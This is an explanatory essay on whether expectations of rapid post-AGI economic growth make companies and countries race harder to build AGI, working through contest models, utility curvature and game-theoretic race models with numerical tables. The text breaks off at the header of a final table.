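# Does a richer expected future after AGI intensify the race to build it?

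## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Companies and governments are competing to develop stronger AI, and some of the people involved expect AGI to bring economic growth far faster than anything on record. That expectation could make rivals race harder, because coming first would be worth more, or it could make them ease off, because people who expect to be rich either way have less reason to take risks.

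The simplest way to study the question is with two competitors, which may be companies or countries, racing to build AGI first. Growth after AGI multiplies consumption, meaning the goods and services people use, by a growth factor G. Suppose that without this growth the winner would consume 1 unit and the loser 1 − b, where b is what the loser goes without and 1 − b is called the loser's share. If b is 0.3 and G is 10, the winner consumes 10 units and the loser 7. Either side can improve its chances of winning by spending more or taking less care, but too little care may lead to a catastrophe that kills both.

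### Two opposing intuitions

The stakes argument is that a more valuable future makes winning matter more and so increases racing. In the example just given, growth raises the winner's advantage from 0.3 units to 3, and a sensible competitor will do more to win 3 units than 0.3. The argument is stronger if losing means something worse than having less. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss writers who think that the first state to reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could take over the world. The loser then could not count on any share of the growth, and whatever made the winner richer would also make it more powerful. They quote Donald Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues oppose racing, and they see little sign so far that China is bent on racing to superintelligence.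 But they think the possibility of such a prize could be enough to start an arms race, since each side's efforts to protect itself would alarm the other.

The opposing intuition rests on the wealth effect, the change in a person's choices that comes from being, or expecting to be, richer. Timothy Currie (2026), in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a draft thesis from February, points out that faster growth raises the loser's consumption as well as the winner's. In Currie's example of a contest over income, a person might risk more to go from $5 to $10 a day than from $50 to $100, although the second gain is ten times larger in dollars. Currie also builds a race model in which faster growth reduces racing. Even a purely selfish competitor who is sure of 7 units after losing may decide that the 3 more from winning are not worth an added chance of death. Rendall and colleagues cite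 Eric Drexler, among others, for the related idea that abundance could largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict.

Currie is cautious about applying this argument to the real world. The argument depends on the loser trusting the winner not to enslave or destroy it, and Currie finds it hard to imagine the United States talking China out of racing by promising enough growth for everyone.

Both intuitions rest on a true premise. One is that three units are more than 0.3, and the other is that extra income benefits the rich less than the poor. To decide between the intuitions, we need a measure of how much outcomes matter to the people choosing.

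### Utility, curvature and the place of extinction

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to someone. Economists prefer it to money for this purpose because of diminishing returns: an extra thousand dollars a year changes a poor person's life and barely registers with a millionaire. Currie uses a standard formula for this, in a framework that builds on Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, where the economist Charles I. Jones weighed AI-driven growth against the risk of extinction:

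u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log(c) when γ = 1

Here c is consumption, with the starting level counted as 1, and log is the natural logarithm. The curvature γ (gamma) governs how fast extra consumption loses its value. At consumption c, a small increase raises utility by c^(−γ) per unit. With γ at 0, the millionth unit is worth as much as the first. With γ at 1, someone ten times richer gets a tenth as much from an extra unit, and every doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69 to utility. With γ at 2, the person ten times richer gets a hundredth as much. Utility also has a ceiling when γ is above 1. When γ is 2, for example, the second term of the formula is −1/c, which rises towards zero as consumption grows, so utility approaches ū but never reaches it. Economists call the curvature constant because γ is the same for rich and poor.

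A competitor deciding how much danger to accept has to compare a rich life with no life at all, so the utility scale needs a value for extinction. Jones and Currie set it at zero. Expected utility is then the chance of survival times the utility of surviving, because the extinction term is zero. The Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2025) gives this product as the quantity to maximise in its notes on a talk by Jones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use a similar zero when they define an existential catastrophe as one that kills everyone or permanently sets global welfare to about zero. The zero is a convention, and what matters is how much higher the utility of ordinary life is.

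The constant ū sets that distance. Adding the same number to the utility of every level of consumption makes no difference to a choice among safe sums of money, but it can reverse a choice between money and survival. Without ū, and with γ at 2, life at the starting level scores −1, which is below the zero assigned to extinction. No amount of wealth would lift the score above zero, so anyone who followed the formula would prefer to die. Currie avoids this by choosing ū to match how people value their own lives. In the United States, on Currie's figures, a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. The marginal utility of consumption at the starting level is 1, so a value of six years means a utility of 6. That makes ū equal to 6 when γ is 1, and 7 when γ is 2.

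Currie's illustration offers a gamble to someone living on $5 a day: their income doubles for life or, with probability p, they die. The highest p worth accepting is the one at which (1 − p) times the utility of the doubled income equals the utility of the present income. Someone living on $50 a day then gets the same offer. The table below takes $5 as the starting level and borrows the figure of six for the person living on it. Someone that poor would probably have a lower figure, which would raise every risk in the table.

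| Curvature (γ) | Utility at $5, then $10 | Highest risk of death worth taking | Utility at $50, then $100 | Highest risk of death worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, then 7 | 14.3% | 15, then 25 | 40% |
| 1 | 6, then 6.69 | 10.4% | 8.30, then 9.00 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 6, then 6.50 | 7.7% | 6.90, then 6.95 | 0.7% |

If utility has no curvature, the richer person takes the larger gamble, as the stakes argument would suggest. When γ is 1, the poorer person takes the larger gamble, and when γ is 2, the richer person refuses almost any risk.

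The middle row also shows that the richer person can be more careful even when both people gain the same utility from doubling their money. When γ is exactly 1, both doublings add 0.69, but the richer person has more to lose, because their life has a utility of 8.30 rather than 6. Currie instead attributes the richer person's caution to the step from $50 to $100 adding less utility, which is true only when γ is above 1. A shrinking prize and a growing loss are separate mechanisms, and a race can have one without the other.

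### What "more valuable" and "more racing" can mean

The claim that AGI makes the future more valuable can mean that everyone gets more, as when growth takes the winner from 1 to 10 and the loser from 0.7 to 7, or that only the winner does, so that the winner has 10 and the loser still has 0.7. The stakes argument is most persuasive in the second case, because a side then gets the growth only by coming first. Currie's argument assumes that growth reaches both sides.

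A more valuable future can also mean that there is more to lose if everybody dies. With γ at 1, a tenfold rise in consumption raises a winner's utility from 6 to 8.30, while the utility of extinction stays at zero. This larger gap between surviving and dying is a reason to be careful. Talk of a prize usually refers to the gap between first and second place, which is a reason to hurry. Growth can widen either gap without changing the other, but people who speak of AGI's enormous stakes often have both in mind.

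"More racing" has a similar problem. Racing intensity is how much money or safety a competitor gives up to be first. An AI company spends the money on chips, power stations and researchers. It gives up safety when it cuts testing short or releases a system it does not understand, and the amount it gives up is the extra risk of catastrophe it accepts. Spending more money mainly hurts the company itself, while a catastrophe of this kind also kills its rivals and all the bystanders. So a company that doubles its budget and one that halves its safety testing are both racing harder, but a finding about one may not hold for the other.

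### How much growth people expected in 2026

Forecasts in 2026 of how AI would affect economic growth differed very widely. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected forecasts for the US economy from five groups. The Forecasting Research Institute, which led the survey, reports 401 respondents from the general public, 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, and 38 forecasters with a record of high accuracy. The median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5% a year, somewhat above official projections. Even if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the economists forecast growth of only 3.5% by 2050, and the experts taken together about 4%. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider 4–5% a reasonable baseline for the next 10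 to 15 years and think rates above 10% extremely unlikely. They are arguing against higher forecasts from people close to the technology. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has spoken of 10–15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to allow for doublings of the economy in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, modelled three paths to 2030 without attaching probabilities to them. AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth in the modest one, and growth reaches 15% a year in the extreme one.

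Moll and Imas recommend converting such rates into levels, which also gives the growth factor, G. Growth of 4.7% a year doubles income in 15 years, so G is 2. Growth of 16.6% makes G 10 over the same period and 100 over 30 years. After 15 years, G is about 1.4 with 2.5% growth and about 51 with 30% growth. At the economists' end of the range, neither intuition matters much, because a G of 1.4 is close to what ordinary growth would bring anyway. The question becomes pressing only if the higher forecasts are right or the competitors believe them.

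Competitors act on their own beliefs, and there is some evidence that people inside AI companies expect more from AI than outsiders do. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared Anthropic's staff with US adults and found that 91% of the staff, against 39% of the public, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, against 5% of US workers. However, these beliefs are about what AI will be able to do, and they do not translate directly into expectations of economic growth. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, which included employees of AI companies, there was more disagreement within each group than between groups, and most of the experts' disagreement was about the economic effects of very capable AI rather than how soon it would arrive.

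### What decides the answer

Even a good forecast of G cannot show whether competitors will race harder, because that depends on what the loser gets, the curvature of the competitors' preferences and what they give up by racing.

The loser's share may change as G rises. A winner made a hundred times richer could easily be generous, but could just as easily dominate everyone else. If b grows along with G, growth widens the gap that the competitors are fighting over, and the loser is no longer comfortable in the way Currie describes.

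How much the gap matters to them depends on curvature, γ. In the table, the richer person accepts a 40% risk of death when γ is 0 but refuses a 1% risk when γ is 2. The formula also assumes that competitors want consumption. A government may instead want to outrank its rival, and gains in rank may not have diminishing returns.

Money spent on the race before AGI arrives comes out of present budgets, so spending a dollar hurts about as much whether the future is rich or poor. Racing can also raise the risk of extinction, and each added percentage point of that risk means a larger expected loss the richer the future would be. The same expected growth could therefore lead a company to spend more on being first while making it less willing to compromise safety.

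## The case that a bigger prize means more racing

The stakes argument is easiest to examine when money is the only cost of racing. Economists study that case with a model called a contest, in which rivals spend to improve their chances of winning a prize and the losers don't get their money back. *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, applies the model to lawsuits, lobbying and bids to host the Olympic Games. The best-known version comes from Gordon Tullock, who in 1980 analysed two players bidding for a political favour.

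### Why spending follows the prize

Two players with wealth w each choose how much to spend, x₁ and x₂. Player 1 wins with probability p = x₁/(x₁ + x₂), so someone who outspends a rival two to one wins two times in three. The prize is worth r, and player 1's expected payoff is

w − x₁ + p·r

One more dollar of spending costs player 1 a dollar. It also raises p by x₂/(x₁ + x₂)², which is worth r times that amount. Player 1 should go on spending until the cost and the benefit are equal:

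r · x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)² = 1

Player 2 faces the same condition with the subscripts swapped, so both players spend the same amount, x. The fraction then becomes x/(2x)², or 1/(4x), so x is r/4, a quarter of the prize.

If the prize is $100 million, each player spends $25 million and expects to come out $25 million ahead. Neither can do better by changing only its own spending. Against a rival who spends $25 million, cutting back to $20 million lowers the expected gain to $24.4 million, and going up to $30 million lowers it to $24.5 million. Together the players spend half the prize, and each has the same even chance of winning as if neither had spent anything.

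If the prize rose to $1 billion and the rival still spent $25 million, player 1 would do best to spend $133 million. The rival would then do best to spend $232 million, and the two would keep adjusting until each spent $250 million. Both the prize and the spending have grown tenfold, but each player's chance of winning is unchanged.

Wealth doesn't affect spending in this model. The players have w whatever they do, and a dollar is worth the same to a rich player as to a poor one, so w doesn't appear in the condition that fixes spending. It is also absent from Corchón's general formula for equal players, in which each puts in effort of ε(n − 1)V/(n²c). Here V is the prize, n the number of players, c the cost of a unit of effort, and ε a measure of how far effort, as opposed to luck, decides the winner. With ε at 1, two players spend a quarter of the prize each, and five players spend 16% each,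 or 80% between them. With ε at 0.5, two players spend an eighth each. The fraction depends on ε and n, but effort stays proportional to the prize.

Corchón also allows for effort that makes the prize bigger, which seems a fair description of AI research. If every dollar spent adds 50 cents to the prize, two players each spend half of the prize's original value, compared with a quarter when the prize is fixed.

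### When the loser gets richer too

Currie's point that growth also enriches the loser makes no difference if utility is linear (γ = 0). The winner consumes G and the loser (1 − b)G, so both players are guaranteed at least (1 − b)G, which has the same effect as w. They compete only for the remaining bG, and each spends a quarter of it. The table keeps b at 0.3 in its first two rows and then changes what the loser gets.

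| Growth after AGI | Winner and loser consume | Gap | Each spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.075 |
| Tenfold, loser's share unchanged | 10 and 7 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Tenfold, winner only | 10 and 0.7 | 9.3 | 2.325 |
| Tenfold, loser almost catches up | 10 and 9.8 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The second row is the clearest case of the stakes argument. The loser ends up seven times richer than the winner would have been without growth, yet both sides still race ten times as hard. The last row shows the argument's limit. If growth narrows the gap between first and second place, racing falls, even though the future is about ten times richer and neither side has diminishing returns.

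In the third row, each player spends more than twice what the winner would consume without growth. Only players who can borrow against the future or find investors can spend that much. Players who can do neither are limited to their budgets, so the richer ones race harder, which is the opposite of the wealth effect.

### Patent races and speed

Corchón notes that economists have derived contest formulas like Tullock's from models of innovation tournaments and patent races. Tullock's contest leaves out time, which Glenn Loury added in 1979. In his model, firms compete for a patent, the discovery could come at any moment, and a firm that invests more tends to get there sooner. Loury's firms pay once, at the start, while those in Tom Lee and Louis Wilde's 1980 model pay for as long as the race lasts. With this change, extra rivals make each firm invest more, whereas in Loury's model they make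 each firm invest less. In both models, a larger prize brings more investment and an earlier discovery.

Some invented numbers illustrate the effect. Two firms compete in Lee and Wilde's version, with a discount rate of 5% a year, and each firm's yearly rate of success is the square root of its yearly spending in billions of dollars. For a prize of $100 million, each firm spends about $1.7 million a year, and the discovery takes 12 years on average. For a prize of $1 billion, each spends about $120 million a year, and the average wait falls to 17 months. Each firm's expected total spending rises from about $20 million to $174 million, which is not far from Tullock's tenfold rise, but the firms spend it over a much shorter time.

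That haste mostly benefits the public when companies are racing to develop a new drug, but it may not when they are racing to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between parties who put an enormous value on being first would leave less time to work out how to make AI systems do what people intend, and would draw money away from safety research.

### AGI as the prize

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, were early to treat AGI as a contest. Their teams try to maximise their chance of winning, provided that they don't lose money on average. Only the team with the best combination of technology and cost takes part, unless several are tied, and with the prize set at 1 it invests

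(highest possible chance of success ÷ cost per unit of research) − difficulty

A team with at best a 50% chance, a unit cost of 0.1 and a difficulty of 1 therefore invests 4 units. Naudé and Dimitri don't vary the prize directly, but they do consider a 50% tax on it, which halves the first term and cuts the investment to 1.5 units. By the same arithmetic, raising the untaxed prize from 1 to 10 would increase the investment from 4 units to 49. The increase is so large partly because the team spends its entire expected gain on winning. If it maximised profit instead and had no active rival, the same change in the prize would increase its investment from 1.2 units to 6.1.

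Naudé and Dimitri also find that a second prize increases investment. Their second prize goes only to teams that do research, so it rewards trying. In the table above, a better-off loser means less racing, but that loser gets its share whether or not it does research. Growth after AGI could benefit losers in either way. A company that comes second may profit from its nearly-as-good system, which is a reason to stay in the race, while a country that never built a system might benefit by buying the winner's products.

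### Races that can end in a shared catastrophe

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, add a danger that both sides share. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates still wins with some probability q, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for the expected harm from a catastrophe. Accelerating is then the better choice, whatever the rival does, when

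(½ − q)(A − B) > c

Here too the total value of AGI plays no part. To see what growth does, let A be G and B be 0.7G, as before, with q at 0.3 and c at 0.2. One country's expected payoffs are:

| | No growth (G = 1) | Tenfold growth (G = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the normal pace | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| It accelerates alone | 0.71 | 8.9 |
| Both accelerate | 0.65 | 8.3 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 0.59 | 7.7 |

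Without growth, a country that breaks a mutual understanding to hold back lowers its payoff from 0.85 to 0.71, so restraint can last if each side trusts the other. With tenfold growth, breaking the understanding raises its payoff from 8.5 to 8.9. Both countries therefore accelerate and end up with 8.3, which is worse for both than restraint. Growth alone creates the prisoner's dilemma of the title, once G reaches about 3.3.

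But the result depends on holding c at 0.2, which is nearly a quarter of the average payoff without growth but only about 2% of it with tenfold growth. This assumes that people lose no more in a catastrophe when they have more to lose. If c also rose tenfold, to 2, restraint would be as stable as it is without growth. Abraham and colleagues say their results could change if c were linked to the rewards.

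They also study a version in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI until it does. In the tenfold case above, a country gains 0.4 by accelerating alone if AGI arrives. If both countries have to set their pace in advance and the chance of arrival is 10% a round, restraint holds as long as it earns about 0.04 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, restraint has to earn 0.4 more. The same prize therefore gives countries a stronger reason to accelerate when they think AGI is close.

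Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models the United States and China as players in a game. Economic growth is highest if they cooperate, but in the basic game each does best by sabotaging the other. Adding "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs makes the rivalry worse, as does the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse or AI that its makers cannot control. A large joint gain is evidently not enough to stop a race when each side can profit at the other's expense.

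Firms can keep racing to build AGI even when reaching it has a negative expected value for them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety, and the more firms there are, the more goes to speed. Below a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for them. Above that number, the danger is so great that the expected value is negative, but they race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that they do so "because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

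This finding is about the number of competitors. The model assumes that being first is enormously valuable, and the critical number is how many firms it takes to turn that value into a collective trap. The finding lends some support to the stakes argument, since a firm needs something to hope for, but it is no evidence that a tenfold prize would make the race more dangerous. In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they can also make it safer, because there is enough for safety work too, but above the critical number they make it more dangerous.

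*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. It describes a "suicide region" in which competitors invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to end up worse off. Because second place is assumed to mean certain doom, even a slim chance of surviving in first place looks better. In the same model, sharing the prize weakens the incentive to deploy first, which is consistent with the contest formula.

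A larger prize might also do harm by attracting more competitors, but economists have not settled whether more competitors are worse. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) studied players who push an unsafe activity towards an unknown threshold beyond which everyone's survival is in danger. Adding players to this model reduces recklessness. A year later, Polborn and two co-authors found the opposite for firms that trade safety for speed. In the earlier model, a player's behaviour also does not simply depend on its own prize, because all players choose the same level of activity even if they value winning differently, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can last.

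Racing also need not be the only possible outcome. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, knowing that a disaster would end both firms' profits. If the firms are level and AI is only a little ahead of what safety research can handle, they may both pause. But all-out racing is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by slowing down alone. This is true even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can. The outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, which the size of the prize cannot determine.

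*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the prisoner's dilemma describes AGI. It grants that advocates of racing see racing as the better choice whatever the rival does, but replies that they may overestimate the benefits and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The second point matters most for the stakes argument, because in the one-shot games above each side takes the other's choice as given. A government that expects its own racing to speed up its rival has to weigh the harm of a faster rival against what it hopes to gain.

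### How the competitors describe the prize

Companies and governments talk about AGI as a prize worth racing for. The White House called its July 2025 AI action plan "Winning the Race", and Google co-founder Sergey Brin pressed the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. Abraham and colleagues cite both, along with estimates that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide.

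SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, gave a higher figure in its 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, an online essay, reports that the filing puts the company's total market at $28.5 trillion, about 80% of it in business applications. The worldwide market for IT and software is only $5 trillion to $6 trillion, so the essay concludes that most of the rest must be the wages of office workers whom AI would replace. Spending a few hundred billion dollars can look like an easy decision when the prize is that large.

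Figures like these are weak evidence for the stakes argument. A company selling shares has a strong incentive to give a high estimate of its market. The figures also measure the total market, while the prize in the contest formula is only how much more the winner gets than the runner-up. If the first company takes 30% of a $20 trillion market and the second takes 28%, the prize for coming first is $400 billion, or 2% of the total. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* also questions whether the first company to build AGI would capture the windfall at all.

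The same caution applies to national estimates. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compared economies that use AI only as a tool with economies in which AI agents work on their own. It estimates that doing without autonomous agents until 2045 would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. That gives a country a reason to want the technology, but it is a reason to get it before a rival only if the country that comes second would have to go without.

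### What the argument has to assume

A richer future means more racing only if the gap between winning and losing grows in utility as well as in consumption. If utility is linear in consumption, the gap grows in both as long as the loser's share stays the same. If each extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the last, the utility gap may not grow, unless the loser gets none of the extra consumption.

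For a bigger prize to mean more racing, the cost of racing also has to stay roughly the same. This is mostly true when the cost is money spent today. But if growth expectations lead rivals to bid up the pay of the same few researchers tenfold, the cost c in Corchón's formula rises with the prize, and spending goes up tenfold with no increase in research.

Extra risk of extinction is a different kind of downside, because the amount a firm stands to lose grows with the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a race model in which firms gain speed by giving up safety, a disaster wipes out everyone's payoff, and a loser otherwise keeps a fixed fraction of what the winner gets. Suppose a firm could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60% by accepting a 3% risk of disaster. If the loser keeps 70%, the expected payoff rises from 0.85 to 0.854, so the risk is just worth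 taking. With a prize ten times larger, the expected payoffs are 8.5 and 8.54, and the firm makes the same choice.

That model leaves out any value in being alive beyond what one consumes. Including that value strengthens the stakes argument, up to a point. One example is a competitor whose utility rises linearly with consumption, whose life at the starting level has a utility of 6 (as in Currie's figures), and who would consume 70% as much after losing as after winning. Without growth, the competitor would accept at most a 5% risk of death to turn certain defeat into certain victory. That maximum rises to 20% with tenfold growth and 29% with hundredfold growth. It never passes 30%, however rich the future becomes, because the loser goes without 30% of the winner's consumption. In Tullock's contest, by contrast, hundredfold growth would multiply spending by a hundred.

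## How growth changes the gain from winning and the cost of trying

Spending rises in proportion to the prize in Tullock's contest because the players value every dollar equally, however many they already have. Eric Drexler, an engineer whose early work was on nanotechnology, drops that assumption and concludes that abundance should make rivals less greedy. He made the case at a conference in London in 2018 and again in a 2024 essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. "Paretotopian" comes from Pareto improvements, which make at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

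### Drexler's thousandfold expansion

Suppose two parties each hold half of a fixed stock of resources, so whatever one gains, the other loses. AI then multiplies the total, and they have to divide the larger amount. Drexler measures the outcome with logarithmic utility (γ = 1), under which every doubling of a party's resources is worth the same. On that measure, an even split compares with a 90% share as follows.

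| Growth in total resources | Gain from taking half | Gain from taking 90% | Change for a rival left with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.588 | −1.609 |
| 50% | 0.405 | 0.993 | −1.204 |
| Thousandfold | 6.908 | 7.496 | 5.298 |

With 50% growth, a party that takes 90% of the total gains more than twice as much as it would from an even split, and its rival ends up far poorer than before. With thousandfold growth, the party that takes 90% gains less than a tenth more than it would from an even split, and its rival, with the other 10%, is still 200 times richer than before.

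Drexler adds that "greed brings risk". He argues that trying to grab most of the total will provoke conflict, and he thinks this risk makes the expected gain from trying negative. He doesn't quantify the risk, but the table gives a rough idea of how high it could be before trying stops being worthwhile. If a failed grab leaves a party with only what it had at the start, then with 50% growth the attempt is worthwhile as long as the chance of failure is below 59%. With thousandfold growth, that chance has to be below 8%, and lower still if failure could mean destruction.

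In the essay, Drexler mentions other ways abundance might reduce rivalry. People can have enough of some things, and many can use the same information at once. Status is harder to share, but in the talk he suggested that billionaires could keep their higher status by building starships while the world's poor had only orbital spacecraft. He accepts that the desire for power over others remains a problem. The argument also depends on stopping the party with more resources from threatening the rest, which Drexler believes defensive technology could do.

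### A gap that stays the same size

Under logarithmic utility, taking 90% of the total instead of half is worth 0.588 more in every row of the table, because having 1.8 times as much always adds the logarithm of 1.8, whatever the size of the total. As the total grows, this advantage shrinks only relative to what both parties gain anyway.

Drexler concedes in a footnote that under logarithmic utility, a rise in yearly income from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as a rise from $100 million to $200 million, yet he thinks most people would be far keener on the first. He concludes that utility depends on the situation from which people view their options, and that someone on $100,000 today would see little difference between $100 million and $200 million a year. A simpler explanation is that the curvature of utility, γ, is above 1. If γ is 2 and $100,000 counts as one unit, the smaller doubling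 adds 0.5 to utility and the larger one adds 0.0005. Someone with those preferences would care much less about the larger doubling, whatever their current income.

Whether the relative gap matters depends on what a competitor must risk. A government considering a war over its share could lose everything that growth would bring, so it should weigh 0.588 against 6.908. A company considering spending another billion dollars on chips gets the 6.908 either way, as does its rival, so that growth gives it no reason to spend less. It should compare the extra 0.588, multiplied by the improvement in its chances, with the cost of spending the billion dollars.

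So with logarithmic utility, Drexler has an argument against fighting but not against outspending a rival.

### The general rule

A short calculation with Currie's utility formula covers other values of γ; the rule and the figures below come from that calculation and not from a published study. The winner consumes G and the loser (1 − b)G. The constant ū is the same for both, so it drops out when one utility is subtracted from the other:

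u(G) − u((1 − b)G) = G^(1−γ) × [1 − (1 − b)^(1−γ)] / (1 − γ)

G appears only in the first factor. Growth therefore multiplies the utility gain from winning by G^(1−γ), provided that the loser's share stays the same. The gain rises with growth when γ is below 1 and falls when γ is above 1. At exactly 1 it equals −log(1 − b), however large G becomes. With b at 0.3, the gains are:

| Curvature (γ) | No growth (G = 1) | Tenfold growth (G = 10) | Thousandfold growth (G = 1,000) |
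|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.03 | 10.3 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.043 | 0.0004 |

At the starting level of consumption, one more unit adds roughly 1 to utility, so a utility gain of 0.36 is worth about 0.36 units of consumption. All four kinds of competitor value winning similarly without growth, but with thousandfold growth, the one with γ = 0.5 values it about 24,000 times as much as the one with γ = 2.

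The bottom row is easy to check by hand. When γ is 2, utility is a constant minus 1/c, so moving from 7 units to 10 adds 1/7 − 1/10, or about 0.043. Moving from 0.7 to 1 adds ten times as much. In the tenfold case, both competitors are already close to the upper limit on utility, so winning raises their utility only slightly.

Drexler's logarithmic utility lies on the boundary, where growth has no effect on the gain. Economists often choose it for convenience, but a slightly different choice would make growth raise or lower the gain. The choice matters less when growth is modest. With 2.5% growth a year for 15 years, G is about 1.45, and the gain from winning rises by 20% if γ is 0.5 and falls by 31% if γ is 2.

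### Money, effort and what they buy

Wealth also affects whether the gain from winning justifies the cost. A rich person can make a large political donation without much discomfort, but a poor person has more use for whatever the donation might bring. *The Power of Money* (Schroyen and Treich, 2016) adds diminishing returns to Tullock's contest to find which effect is stronger. It analyses three contests that differ in the kinds of effort and prize.

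In all three, a player who puts in twice as much effort as the other has 2^m to 1 odds of winning, where m (Corchón's ε) measures how much effort matters relative to luck. Schroyen and Treich cite an estimate that m was 0.7 for battles in seventeenth-century Europe and 3.4 for the Second World War.

Their "privilege contest" is one in which players spend money on something with no financial value, such as prestige or victory in a war over ideology. If the prize adds r to utility and both players have wealth w, each spends the amount x at which

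u′(w − x) = (m / 4x) × r

Here u′ is the utility of one more dollar. The left side is the utility lost by spending that dollar, and the right side is what it adds to the chance of winning, times the value of the prize. More wealth reduces the utility lost but doesn't change the value of the prize, so spending rises. In one of their examples, γ and m are both 2 and the prize is 1. Solving the condition gives spending of 6.4 each for players with 10 units of wealth and 14.6 each for players with 20, so the richer pair also spend a larger fraction of their wealth.

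The "ability contest" reverses this. Players compete for money by working or training, as athletes do, and wealth doesn't make an hour of training any less tiring. The condition becomes

(m / 4x) × [u(w + r) − u(w)] = c′(x)

where r is now a sum of money and c′(x) is the discomfort of a little more effort. Wealth affects only the bracket, which is the utility of the prize money, and it makes the bracket smaller. With logarithmic utility and a prize of 4, raising each player's wealth from 6 to 16 reduces effort from 0.36 to 0.24.

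When players spend money to win money, as in lobbying or a lawsuit, both effects are present. Schroyen and Treich call this the "rent-seeking contest", and each player spends up to the point at which

(m / 4x) × [u(w + r − x) − u(w − x)] = ½ × [u′(w + r − x) + u′(w − x)]

The left side is the gain from a slightly better chance of winning. The right side is the average loss of utility from spending a dollar, which is larger for a player who then loses. Wealth shrinks both sides. Under constant absolute risk aversion, it shrinks them equally and so has no effect on spending. But Schroyen and Treich think it more plausible that people become warier of a gamble when they already face other risks. In that case, wealth increases spending, though perhaps not by much. With logarithmic utility, m = 1.5 and a prize of 10, players with 10 units of wealth spend 3.3 each and players with 18 spend 3.6.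 With linear utility, they would spend 3.75. Spending approaches that figure as wealth grows, because the prize becomes small compared with what the players own.

Schroyen and Treich conclude that the effect of wealth depends on the contest, and they find no general support for the belief that the rich lobby more or that poverty causes conflict. When one player is richer than the other, the effect also depends on whose wealth grows. In the privilege contest, making the richer player even richer discourages the poorer one, but making the poorer player richer leads both to spend more. In the ability contest, extra wealth for the richer player reduces both players' effort.

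Wealth can also make both spending easier and winning more valuable. Schroyen and Treich point to an earlier model in which the loser "dies" and has a utility of zero. A wealthier player in that model has more to live for and can survive only by winning. A country that expected to be destroyed if it lost the AGI race would be in a similar position. The same incentive would not apply to a catastrophe that killed winner and loser alike, because extra spending would not protect against it.

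### A prize that grows as well

In all these results, players become richer while the prize stays the same size, but growth after AGI would enlarge the prize too. Schroyen and Treich mention a prize that depends on wealth as a possible extension, and expect it would generally strengthen the case for spending more.

In the ability contest, two players with wealth of 6, again with logarithmic utility, compete for a prize of 4, and each exerts effort of 0.36. If their wealth rises to 60 and the prize stays at 4, effort falls to 0.13. If the prize also rises to 40, effort returns to 0.36, because winning would again raise a player's wealth by two-thirds. A rich person may well put less effort into winning a fixed sum, but we can infer little from that about a race in which the prize grows with everyone's wealth.

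The race to AGI also differs from the rent-seeking contest in its timing. Companies and governments pay for chips and researchers before AGI arrives, and the growth comes afterwards. The wealth that reduces the value of winning is therefore future wealth, while the wealth that eases the pain of spending is what they have now. In the simplest version, each side has w to spend or consume today and maximises

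u(w − x) + p × u(G) + (1 − p) × u((1 − b)G)

where p is its chance of winning. This has the same form as the privilege contest. The prize is a fixed amount of utility from the standpoint of today's budget, and the G^(1−γ) rule gives its size. With b at 0.3, m at 1 and a present budget of 1, each side spends the following share of its budget:

| Curvature (γ) | No growth after AGI | Tenfold growth | Thousandfold growth |
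|---|---|---|---|
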